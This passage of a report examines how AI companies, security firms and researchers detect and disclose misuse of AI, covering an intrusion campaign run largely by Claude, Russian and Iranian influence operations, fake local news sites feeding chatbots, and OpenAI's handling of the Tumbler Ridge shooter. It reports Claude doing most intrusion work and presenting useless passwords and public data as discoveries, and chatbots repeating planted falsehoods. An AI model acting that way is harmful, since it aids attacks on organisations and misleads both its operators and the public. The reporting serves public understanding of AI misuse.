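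Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude's output also included passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

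During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic's team used Claude to analyse the data, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Monitoring cut the campaign short, but only after those organisations had been breached. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by overstating the number of organisations breached as 30.

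Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security and that the infrastructure overlapped with earlier Chinese operations. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence he could not reveal.

Security specialists complained that Anthropic's report gave them nothing to use. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Researcher Daniel Card called the affair a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Jen Easterly, the former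 CISA director, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but asked which tasks AI had actually sped up and how often people had to step in.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had chosen not to publish them. This answers part of the complaint, since those partners could search their networks. But a county government or small clinic is unlikely to have such an agreement, and independent researchers could not test the attribution to China. The dispute over autonomy was narrower than the headlines suggested, because Klein himself said that people had built the framework, the hardest part, and that Claude moved to each new stage only after a person had reviewed its work. He thought the job would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

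In September 2026, Anthropic published indicators for several of its cases, including internet addresses and Telegram groups. Outsiders can at least compare these with other records.

### Russian and Iranian fronts

OpenAI's cases of October 2026 were easier for outsiders to check because both operations published their work. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told Huo that the Russians had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors to save work, and that this helped get them caught.

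One of those reports described how the operatives posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded some schools to hold activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news site covered one of the events, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found, because a politician had responded in public. The Peruvian outlet Extra had independently reported one such event at a school.

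OpenAI could not simply trust the operatives' own reports, because the operatives also took credit for events they had not caused. Staff have a reason to exaggerate when they report to a boss, so an AI company that reads their updates has to look elsewhere for evidence of the effects.

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists, who pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran to small publications. According to Antoniuk, the articles OpenAI identified date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operation placed articles for more than a year before OpenAI exposed it. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor, which later took down their author pages, Huo reports. Posts by another persona stayed up in the section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish. OpenAI thought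 a commercial contractor might be behind the operation but could not identify one.

Both companies try to measure how far such operations get. Anthropic uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on a single platform) to six. It rated the first two operations in the table, and OpenAI assessed the other two in its own way.

| Operation | What it produced | How far it got |
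|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Daily news items and scripts | Broadcast daily on FM radio and carried by local outlets; category four |
| French agency's fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little visible engagement; category two |
| Russian front in Latin America | Forged leaks, audio scripts, research by local staff | Fact-checks, official denials and the Polish politician's response |
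| Iranian fake journalists | Nearly 100 articles, batches of social media comments | About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers; few reactions to the comments |

The operation that produced the most text had the least effect. The successful ones reached the existing audience of a radio station, a school system or a magazine. An AI company is well placed to stop mass production of text, but these operations did not work because text was easy to produce. OpenAI observed that both of its cases closely resembled influence operations from before AI. None of these measures shows whether anyone changed their mind.

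### A spy operation that Microsoft also described

Anthropic's work on the Russian-speaking espionage operator whose agents kept rebuilding its malicious software is a rare case of overlap with another company's work. Anthropic found that the operator had compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. When a guest connected, the network redirected their traffic to the operator's servers, which showed fake prompts to install malicious software. The operator was especially interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

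Microsoft's threat intelligence team had described this method of theft, which it called CaptiveCrunch, in a July 2026 report, two months before Anthropic's. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of how the break-ins worked, but it can't confirm how much of the work Claude did, which only Anthropic's logs can show. By the time Anthropic acted, the operator had taken mail records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

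### Where monitoring cannot reach

Developers of open-weight models have no user accounts to close or logs to read. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but users can often train the refusals away. Attack frameworks such as PentAGI are also public. An attacker who runs one with an open-weight model leaves traces only on the victims' machines and the open web, where a security firm might notice them but an AI company would not.

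Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that the Chinese group had used Claude. She told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a state-sponsored hacker to build something in-house, away from a company with a large security team. She suspected that the group wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. That is speculation, and the group may have wanted a better model than it had. Either way, the cases that AI companies publish involve people who chose a monitored service, so they may not include the most careful attackers.

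Other users divide their work between companies. In October 2024 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called "Stop News", apparently run by a marketing company. A year later the operation was back, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), and was making videos with other companies' AI tools and posting them on YouTube. OpenAI says the operation's uses of ChatGPT included writing prompts for those tools. OpenAI therefore saw the prompt for a video, another company saw the request to generate it, and YouTube saw the finished video. If one of them bans the operation, it only has to replace that company's service.

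Criminals can also hide behind honest customers. Businesses connect their software to an AI model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to bill. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist built a scanner that searched public software packages for exposed keys, then ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The hacktivist switched between keys so that the traffic blended in with that of their owners. The campaign broke into at least 14 of its 42 targets, and one lost about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a single person. An AI company that bans an account in such a case punishes the key's owner, who is also a victim, and investigating the account means reading an innocent firm's traffic.

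Sometimes users don't know which model is answering them. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own. One request, from a user probably connected to the Chinese military, contained surveillance footage of a person being tracked. Anthropic could therefore see requests from people who had never signed up for its service or agreed to its terms. That may help catch a spy, but it also exposes the private material of everyone else whose requests were forwarded.

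Some groups manipulate AI without an account with the AI company. Russian groups publish false stories so that chatbots will find and repeat them. According to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), the research firm CASM Technology reported in July 2026 that chatbots had cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. Monitoring for hostile users won't detect such an operation because the people asking the questions are doing nothing wrong, so the company has to examine its model's answers and sources instead.

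### How much goes unseen?

No company can count the harmful users it missed, so the numbers it publishes cover only those it caught. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample leaves out people who gave away little. The share of accounts that posed a medium or higher risk rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second.

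Better detection alone could produce that change. Suppose the service has 500 riskier attackers and 1,000 low-risk ones in both periods. If the company first catches 20 percent of each group, it has 100 riskier accounts and 200 others, so a third are riskier. If it then catches 51 percent of the riskier group and the same 200 others, the riskier share rises to 56 percent, although the attackers have not changed. Guru and colleagues concede that improved detection may have contributed. They also point out that more users asked for help with work inside networks they had already entered, which makes a real shift more plausible, though its size remains uncertain.

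Companies could estimate how many operations they miss by using the method biologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. Suppose an AI company finds 40 operations and a social platform finds 50, with ten on both lists. The platform has found a quarter of the operations the AI company found. If it also finds a quarter of all operations, its 50 imply a total of 200. Together the two companies have found 80 and missed 120. This works only if the lists are independent. If the companies tip each other off, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. They must also agree on which cases are the same operation, which is harder without shared public identifiers.

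### Why companies publish the cases they do

Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are its most notable and novel ones and do not represent typical misuse. Choosing such cases is a sensible way to warn people about new methods, but readers cannot tell from the report how common AI-run intrusions are, or whether ordinary fraud does more harm. Striking cases can also make a company look vigilant and its model look powerful. In its report on the Chinese campaign, Anthropic asked why it should keep releasing models that people can misuse this way. Its answer, that the same abilities are crucial for defence, may well be true, but it is also an argument for buying the product.

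Commercial interest can shape which threats get attention. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed two campaigns of Chinese origin. One criticized the building of data centers in the United States, and the other falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI found no sign that the operations had spread meaningfully beyond their own accounts, but it called them significant because they targeted the infrastructure of American AI. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) presents the publication as a defense of open debate against hidden foreign participants. OpenAI has every right to expose lies about itself, but it also depends on those data centers, and people could mistake residents' objections about electricity bills for part of a Chinese campaign. OpenAI did acknowledge that the operators were exploiting existing concerns.

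In its 2026 report, Anthropic likewise lists commercial rivals alongside spies and fraudsters. It accuses seven Chinese labs of distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said that operators tied to Alibaba had used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The same week, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation. The agencies' support makes the accusations somewhat more credible, although outsiders can't tell how much it rests on evidence from the companies making them.

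Companies also have a reason to stay silent, since it is embarrassing for a company to admit that its product was used to break into a government agency. A company that publishes no cases may have a safer service, or it may not be looking for misuse. Ranking companies higher for publishing fewer cases would be a mistake, because it would reward them for staying silent.

Outside checks have mostly supported the companies' findings where outsiders could look. The supposed Israeli expert institute that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 listed at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts among its affiliates. None of them had heard of it, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, by a former director of the federal Foreign Malign Influence Center. Checks like this confirm the public side of an operation, such as a fake website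 or an invented author, but outsiders still have to take the company's word for the prompts and much of the evidence about who wrote them.

### Election promises in 2024 and 2026

In February 2024, technology companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference. They pledged to work against realistic AI-made audio, video and images that impersonate candidates or officials, or that mislead people about how to vote. The accord was voluntary and set no targets. It also did not cover text, so it would not have applied to the chatbot-written comments against Ellen Marsh.

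That May, Senator Warner wrote to every signatory, asking them to follow through. Falls Church News-Press' *Sen Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through on Commitments* (2024) lists 26 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. Federal agencies were also monitoring election threats, and leaders of the FBI, CISA and ODNI were due to update Warner's committee on them in public the same week.

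By 2026 the federal agencies had stopped warning the public, and more depended on what companies chose to do. On 16 March Sen. Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies, which MeriTalk lists. Nine had signed in 2024, and the other eight, including Midjourney, Reddit and Cohere, had not. His office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) describes requests for transparency, collaboration and enforcement. Warner had no power to insist, and in the letters he could only "strongly encourage" the companies to act.

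Civil-society groups added their own appeal on 17 June. Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026) argued that widespread redistricting had left voters confused about where and how to vote, which made false information more dangerous. On 20 October, two weeks before the vote, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* that senior Democrats on intelligence and election oversight had again pressed social media companies and AI developers for stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content.

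A few days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had told Drozdiak that their rules forbid using their products to deceive people about elections and voting. An OpenAI spokesperson also called detecting misuse a core priority for its investigators. The companies' published cases partly support these statements, but rules and a list of successes can't show whether a company's efforts have weakened since 2024. That would require comparable figures for both years, such as how many investigators worked on elections and how quickly they acted on tips.

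Google and Microsoft had both signed the 2024 accord, but their chatbots repeated the Talarico deepfake's accusation. A single failure does not prove a decline, especially since far more people now get information from chatbots. On the eve of the vote, Dille (2026) wrote in *Tech companies brace for AI-driven election misinformation* that companies were under pressure to protect the election because of this growing reliance.

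Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms, and from 3 January 2027 they can issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers say they will pursue, with one heading for platforms, privacy and elections. Congress could subpoena what Warner's letters only requested, including records of how many suspicious accounts a company flagged, how many its staff investigated, and when it told anyone.

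## What do private intelligence firms and independent researchers add?

Congress can demand an AI company's records, but almost everyone else who looks for AI-enabled threats has to work from outside. Security firms watch their clients' computers. Other companies, universities and non-profit groups study public posts, examine victims' phones or ask chatbots test questions. In the last weeks before the 2026 midterms, outsiders like these exposed a network of fake local news sites and a fake accuser of a Senate candidate. Their findings depend heavily on who pays them and what data they can still get.

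### Where the data and the money come from

When a security company such as CrowdStrike finds an intruder on one client's machines, it can search all its other clients' machines for the same traces. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) divides what such firms produce into free public reports, fuller private reports for subscribers, and custom protection at a much higher price. It argues that the free reports mainly advertise the paid services. Customers cannot easily measure how well a product protects them, so a firm demonstrates its skill by analyzing a dramatic attack. The free reports still help organizations that buy nothing. A hospital, for example, can search its own records for the traces they describe.

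Firms that track influence operations work mostly from public material. Graphika maps which accounts follow and repeat one another. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and keeps a catalogue of false claims. Its *Media Imposter Tracking Center* is free to read, but it is on the same website as services the company sells to AI developers, platforms, advertisers and defense customers.

University and non-profit groups depend on grants, donations and their institutions' budgets. The best known in this field is Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which examines the devices of dissidents and journalists who suspect someone is spying on them. Access Now, a digital rights group, runs a helpline for such people. Fact-checkers and newsrooms rely on interviews and archives, and get their money from readers, advertisers and sometimes the platforms.

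| Monitor | Main evidence | Who pays | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security company | Clients' machines, investigations of break-ins | Clients | Attacks on people who cannot afford it |
| Influence tracker | Public posts, websites, test questions to chatbots | Platforms, brands, AI companies, governments | Private messages, and subjects no client cares about |
| University or non-profit group | Victims' devices, helpline calls, public posts | Grants, donors, universities | Whatever a small staff has no time for |
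| Fact-checker or newsroom | Interviews, archives, detection tools | Readers, advertisers, platforms | Operations that never become news |

### Attacks on people who are not customers

On 1 October 2018, Citizen Lab reported that an operator it linked to the Saudi government had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident studying in Canada, with Pegasus. The spyware came from the Israeli firm NSO Group, which sells only to governments. Abdulaziz had been planning a social media campaign with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who was murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul the day after the report. No one has established whether the surveillance led to the murder. Citizen Lab found the infection only because it was already studying how NSO's customers abused human rights.

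Maschmeyer and colleagues collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centers. Of the commercial reports, 82 (13 percent) discussed a threat to civil society, meaning people such as dissidents, journalists and campaigners. Only 22 (3.5 percent) made such a threat their main subject. Most of the independent reports did focus on civil society.

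They also traced how firms covered three operations against civil society, of which investigators attributed one to Russia and two to China. Even in the case where they least expected bias, the firms' reporting was clearly selective. An analyst at a prominent firm told them that a public report needs something unique, such as a new tactic. A well-known victim also helps, because potential clients resemble the victim. A firm therefore has little reason to report on a dissident who clicks on an ordinary malicious link.

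A firm's choice of what to publish is only part of the problem, since it can report only the intrusions it sees. Suppose hackers carry out 1,000 intrusions, 250 against civil society and 750 against companies and governments. If security firms see 4 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, they know of ten intrusions against civil society and 300 against companies and governments. If they then publish one in ten at random, readers will see about one civil society case and 30 of the others. Civil society suffered a quarter of the intrusions but makes up about 3 percent of the published cases. Choosing cases more fairly would barely change that, because the firms have few sensors among civil society groups.

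Deibert, who co-wrote the study, directs Citizen Lab, the kind of organisation that comes out best in it. Citizen Lab and similar centres exist largely to study threats to civil society, so their reports cannot show what share of all attacks those threats make up, which nobody knows. The sample also ends in 2018, before AI companies began publishing cases of misuse. An AI company sees the attacker's account whether or not the victim could pay a security firm, and Anthropic's 2026 cases included surveillance systems for monitoring dissidents. Such cases may correct some of the bias, though only for attackers who use a monitored model.

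The bias matters for elections because a small political campaign, such as Ellen Marsh's, has more in common with Abdulaziz than with a bank.

### Local news for chatbots

On 14 October 2026, VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence firm, published a blog post about 37 American websites that posed as local news outlets, with names such as "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". By the next day, the firm had found the operation in at least 14 states, with 460 pages of content (Johnson, 2026, *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*).

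The sites made little sense as journalism, repeating hundreds of times, with small changes, that a certain candidate was the stronger choice on housing or taxes. Each state usually had five or six sites that cited one another, some posing as news outlets and others as opinion pages. Many news organisations block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, but these sites were set up to let them in. Their builders apparently hoped that when a voter asked a chatbot which candidate was better on housing, it would search the web and find one of their pages answering that question.

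The sites sometimes appeared in AI answers. VisionHeight confirmed that the AI search service Perplexity had cited one of them as its first source. NPR ran its own test less than two weeks before the election, at least a week after VisionHeight's post. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that when asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the "Kalamazoo Beacon". The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Huo reported that Google's products avoided promoting the sites.

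No one, including VisionHeight, has publicly identified the operator of the sites, and NPR could not reach whoever ran them. Most of the candidates the sites promoted were Democrats, but the House Democrats' campaign committee and JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona candidate the sites favored, denied involvement. The operator may well be an American doing something legal. Renée DiResta, the former Stanford researcher now at Georgetown University, told NPR that campaigns would naturally try to get their message into chatbots' answers but that posing as a news outlet was deceptive.

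This uncertainty shows one advantage of private monitors. VisionHeight could investigate without first knowing whether the operator was foreign. A federal team limited to foreign influence would have had to settle that question early, and a team without that limit would have revived the 2020 dispute over officials monitoring Americans' speech. A private firm's mistake can still hurt people, but the firm cannot open a government investigation into a platform that ignores it.

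Outsiders find it much harder to measure how far such a campaign spreads through chatbots than through social media. Lawfare points out that a false claim in a chatbot's answer leaves no post for anyone to flag. Researchers can only ask the chatbots questions and count the bad answers, so the result depends on which questions they ask. In 2025 NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network about a third of the time. Academics writing in the *Misinformation Review* tested the same idea and found about 5 percent, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation*. In 2026 CASM Technology measured something slightly different and found about one answer in six.

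NewsGuard sells AI companies protection against false claims, which gives it a commercial reason to look for high numbers, but that doesn't make its count wrong. Testing chatbots with a propaganda network's own claims is a reasonable way to find their weak points, but it is weak evidence of what ordinary users see. The academics found that the failures clustered in "data voids", subjects with little reliable information. They saw little evidence that Russia was successfully grooming the chatbots, but they accepted that someone could create a data void on purpose. A House race that local reporters barely cover is already close to being a data void.

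### A false accuser in Texas

The other October case targeted James Talarico. In September, someone opened an X account under the name of one of his real former students, and a month later, on 20 October, used it to post a video in which a man falsely accused him of misconduct. Fifteen automated accounts shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up, according to *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), a newsletter article openly hostile to the administration.

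Outsiders did most of the checking within a day:

| Who | What they established | How |
|---|---|---|
| Lead Stories, a fact-checking site | The man in the video was not the former student, who said Talarico had never mistreated him | A phone call |
| NewsGuard | Chatbots were repeating the accusation | Test questions |
| Graphika | Storm-1516 made the video | Comparison with the group's earlier work |

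The phone call was the most useful of these checks for a voter. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) also ran the post's videos through a detection tool, which rated them more than 99 percent likely to be AI-generated. But the tool cannot show whether an accusation is true, because a real person can lie and an honest person's video can contain AI editing. Another video that month used pictures of a former intern to smear Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called it a "fairly low-tech fake", according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people to malign Senate* (2026). The former intern told reporters that the claims were invented and damaged her reputation too.

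The early hours mattered most because chatbots had no rebuttal to find. Brandt wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that almost 24 hours after the post, Google's AI Overview supported the accusation by citing pages that never mentioned it. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September. Brandt wants chatbots to tell users when information on a subject is scarce. Fact-checkers also help, because their published work gives chatbots accurate information to retrieve.

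A week after the post, copies of the videos were still online, some with hundreds of shares. CISA, which had identified such videos as Russian in earlier elections, did not respond to the Associated Press. In *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico*, Shalev (2026) found no statement as of 2 November from the FBI, CISA or the director of national intelligence that named Russia. Senator Warner and Representative Himes did blame Russia, but both are Democrats, and the video attacked a Democrat.

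In 2024 the same group had used a former student's identity in a video accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, and US intelligence publicly linked the video to Russia, according to the AI Incident Database. Graphika's finding in 2026 came about as fast as the government's had in the Bucks County case, so private monitors made up for the lost speed, at least in a race that could have decided control of the Senate. But they could not offer voters a government's secret evidence, and none had a duty to warn anyone.

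### Who may accuse a state?

Private firms can accuse a foreign government without anyone's permission. Their analysts usually begin by grouping incidents that share servers, code or habits, and give the group a neutral label. Microsoft labels groups it is still trying to understand "Storm" plus a number, as in Storm-1516. Linking a group to a country takes evidence about who directs it, such as targets that would interest only one government. Firms often add a level of confidence, as Graphika did when it attributed the Talarico video to Storm-1516 with high confidence. This level reflects the analysts' own judgment of their evidence and doesn't give outsiders a way to check it.

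Darren Linvill of Clemson found a clue that is easier to check, which is that accounts that shared the new videos had also shared older Storm-1516 material. An imitator could copy the group's style from news reports but would find it harder to use its accounts. This evidence links the videos to the group, but the group's link to Russia rests on earlier work, including what US intelligence said in 2024. If the government publishes no new findings, private researchers will have to rely on old ones while the groups change.

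Attributions also tend to become more definite as people repeat them. Linvill said the videos were likely the work of the same network, and Brandt called Storm-1516 "Russia-linked". Shalev's newsletter described the people behind the video as "Vladimir Putin's operatives".

Intelligence firms rarely use the same name for the same threat group. The Russian military intelligence unit that broke into the Democratic National Committee in 2016 is Fancy Bear to CrowdStrike, APT28 to Mandiant and Forest Blizzard to Microsoft. Other researchers call the influence operation that Microsoft tracks as Storm-1679 Matryoshka or Operation Overload. The names differ partly because of branding, but firms also see different pieces of an operation, and one firm's group may cover half of the activity that another firm puts under a single name. In 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a guide matching their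 names for dozens of groups. Even so, a county official who receives alerts about two differently named groups may not know that they describe the same attacker.

Private researchers can help correct early mistakes about who carried out an attack. In February 2018 malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and some early clues pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at Kaspersky showed that the attackers had forged a key clue, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military officers. A government that had acted on the first clues could have punished the wrong country during delicate talks between the two Koreas.

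Mistakes in identifying influence operations can harm individuals. In 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy launched Hamilton 68, a public dashboard tracking about 600 Twitter accounts that it linked to Russian influence, but it did not publish the list. Journalists often described the accounts as Russian bots. Internal emails released in 2023 show that Twitter staff had worked out which accounts were on the list and believed that many belonged to ordinary people. The Alliance replied that it had never said Russia controlled all of them and that the press had misread the dashboard. Either way, the people on the list could not object, because it was secret. VisionHeight's refusal to guess who ran the fake news sites looks sensible by comparison, even though it left voters without an answer.

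### Researchers lose data, grants and legal safety

Linvill's clue depended on knowing what an account had posted before, and such data has become harder to get. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data for researchers. Its cheapest package for large customers cost about $42,000 a month. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed journalists and researchers which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Academic and non-profit researchers can apply to use its replacement, but most newsrooms cannot. Platforms have some legitimate concerns, since researchers' data can include the posts of people who never agreed to take part. Still, a university team usually can't pass a high price on to clients as a firm can.

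Funding became scarcer too. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, began cancelling grants for work on misinformation. It said it would not support research that others could use to infringe Americans' protected speech. Earlier that year Meta had announced that it would stop paying fact-checkers in the United States. Lead Stories, which exposed the Talarico video with a phone call, had been one of those fact-checkers.

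The third pressure was legal. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published research critical of the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, writing that X was punishing the group for its speech. X also sued Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, which laid off staff in 2024 and blamed the cost of defending itself. In December 2025 the State Department barred several Europeans who work against online disinformation and hate speech from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. These actions, along with the subpoenas and lawsuits that preceded the end of Stanford's election work, give a small research group reason to avoid American politics, even if it expects to win in court.

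Commercial firms have survived this better than universities, but they have not replaced the universities' work. A firm's private report goes to its subscribers, while an academic usually has to publish a method that others can repeat. Without the *Misinformation Review* test, for example, NewsGuard's figure of one answer in three would have stood as the main estimate.

### What the market reaches

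Security companies monitor machines in many countries at once and can afford staff whom no university could hire. An Israeli firm found a campaign aimed at American voters although no American agency had asked it to look. Paying clients don't always decide what firms investigate. For example, Graphika helped expose a Pentagon operation.

But a firm has to gain something from an investigation, even if only publicity. The Talarico video drew several investigations within a day because the race was nationally important and the lie was spectacular. Investigating a false story about a county clerk would bring a firm neither customers nor headlines, and the clerk probably couldn't pay for the work. Access Now's helpline and some security firms offer free help, but the victim usually has to notice the problem first, and a clerk can't see what a chatbot tells other people.

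The fake news sites give an idea of how much the market misses. They promoted candidates for judgeships, secretary of state and local offices as well as for Congress. NPR tested what ChatGPT said about competitive House races, so its figures don't show what ChatGPT told voters who asked about judicial candidates.

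## When should an AI company report a user to the authorities?

A fact-checker who doubts a video can publish the evidence and let readers judge it, but an AI company that suspects a user of planning a killing has evidence from private conversations, which usually only the police can act on. A referral is a company's report about a particular user to the police or another authority. In June 2025 OpenAI considered making a referral and decided against it.

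OpenAI's automated system had flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. The company closed the account but did not notify the police. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then shot herself (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

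### What OpenAI saw

Sixteen days after the attack, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that staff had reviewed the user's account and had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required (O'Leary, 2026). Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the safety team recommended calling the police and that senior executives, including Sam Altman, overruled it. If that is true, the wording of the threshold mattered less than who made the final decision.

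The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The province says OpenAI met with provincial officials the day after the shooting, in a meeting planned before the attack, and did not mention the shooter's ChatGPT account. SeekYourSounds reports that a day later the company asked those officials for the RCMP's contact details, so it apparently had no established contact with Canada's national police.

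OpenAI also failed to notice that the killer had used a second ChatGPT account, despite a system meant to stop banned users from coming back. It discovered the account only after the police named her. In November 2026, *Mother Jones* alleged that ChatGPT had advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories and on testing her gun's magazine in the months before the attack, according to *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026). If those conversations came after the June ban, they took place on an account that OpenAI had failed to link to her. The public argument has mostly concerned the decision not to call the police in June, but if the report is right, the later conversations contained much better evidence, and nobody at the company was weighing it.

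### Would a call have prevented the attack?

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). That is possible, but the police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home several times over her mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025, and had once seized guns there. US prosecutors have charged an American, James Cody Bryant, with conspiring in the attack, and the messages in which the two allegedly prepared it began in November 2025. In June 2025, OpenAI could have told the police about several days of violent talk from a teenager they had already visited, five months before the first known preparations.

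A referral might still have mattered because a note in the police file about the chats would have been a reason not to return the guns. Their owner successfully petitioned to get them back, and a relative said the police returned them about a month before the shooting. Police said in February that they had never held the two main weapons, but a court filing in November alleged that they had returned a gun she used. Until a court resolves this, nobody can say how much difference a referral would have made.

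### Canada's response

Solomon and other ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the attack and were disappointed by the meeting. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless the company quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The province's premier, David Eby, wanted a national reporting threshold for AI companies. Altman later apologised to the town, and Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

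O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI would respond by setting up direct contacts with Canadian police and getting better at spotting banned users who return. It had also loosened its criteria for referrals, so reviewers no longer needed to see a target, a means and a time before concluding that someone might be about to commit violence. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account.

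O'Leary said only that the change happened "several months ago". Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before 10 February, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently closed, including Van Rootselaar's. Solomon later said that the company would recheck its earlier cases and pass on any that met the new standard. An OpenAI spokesperson did not confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

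British Columbia's privacy commissioner's office is still trying to find out what happened in June 2025. It asked OpenAI for its policies and for details of the chatbot's interactions with Van Rootselaar. The office says the company did not comply, so it opened an investigation in June 2026 and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the documents. The Canadian Press reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

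### Who decides now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's current process. Software flags an account, and trained staff read the flagged conversation in context. They dismiss most harmless cases or ban the user, and they pass signs of serious real-world harm to a smaller group that investigates further using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the hard cases. The company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Banned users can appeal to OpenAI, but the company describes no appeal against a police referral, which a user may first learn about from an officer.

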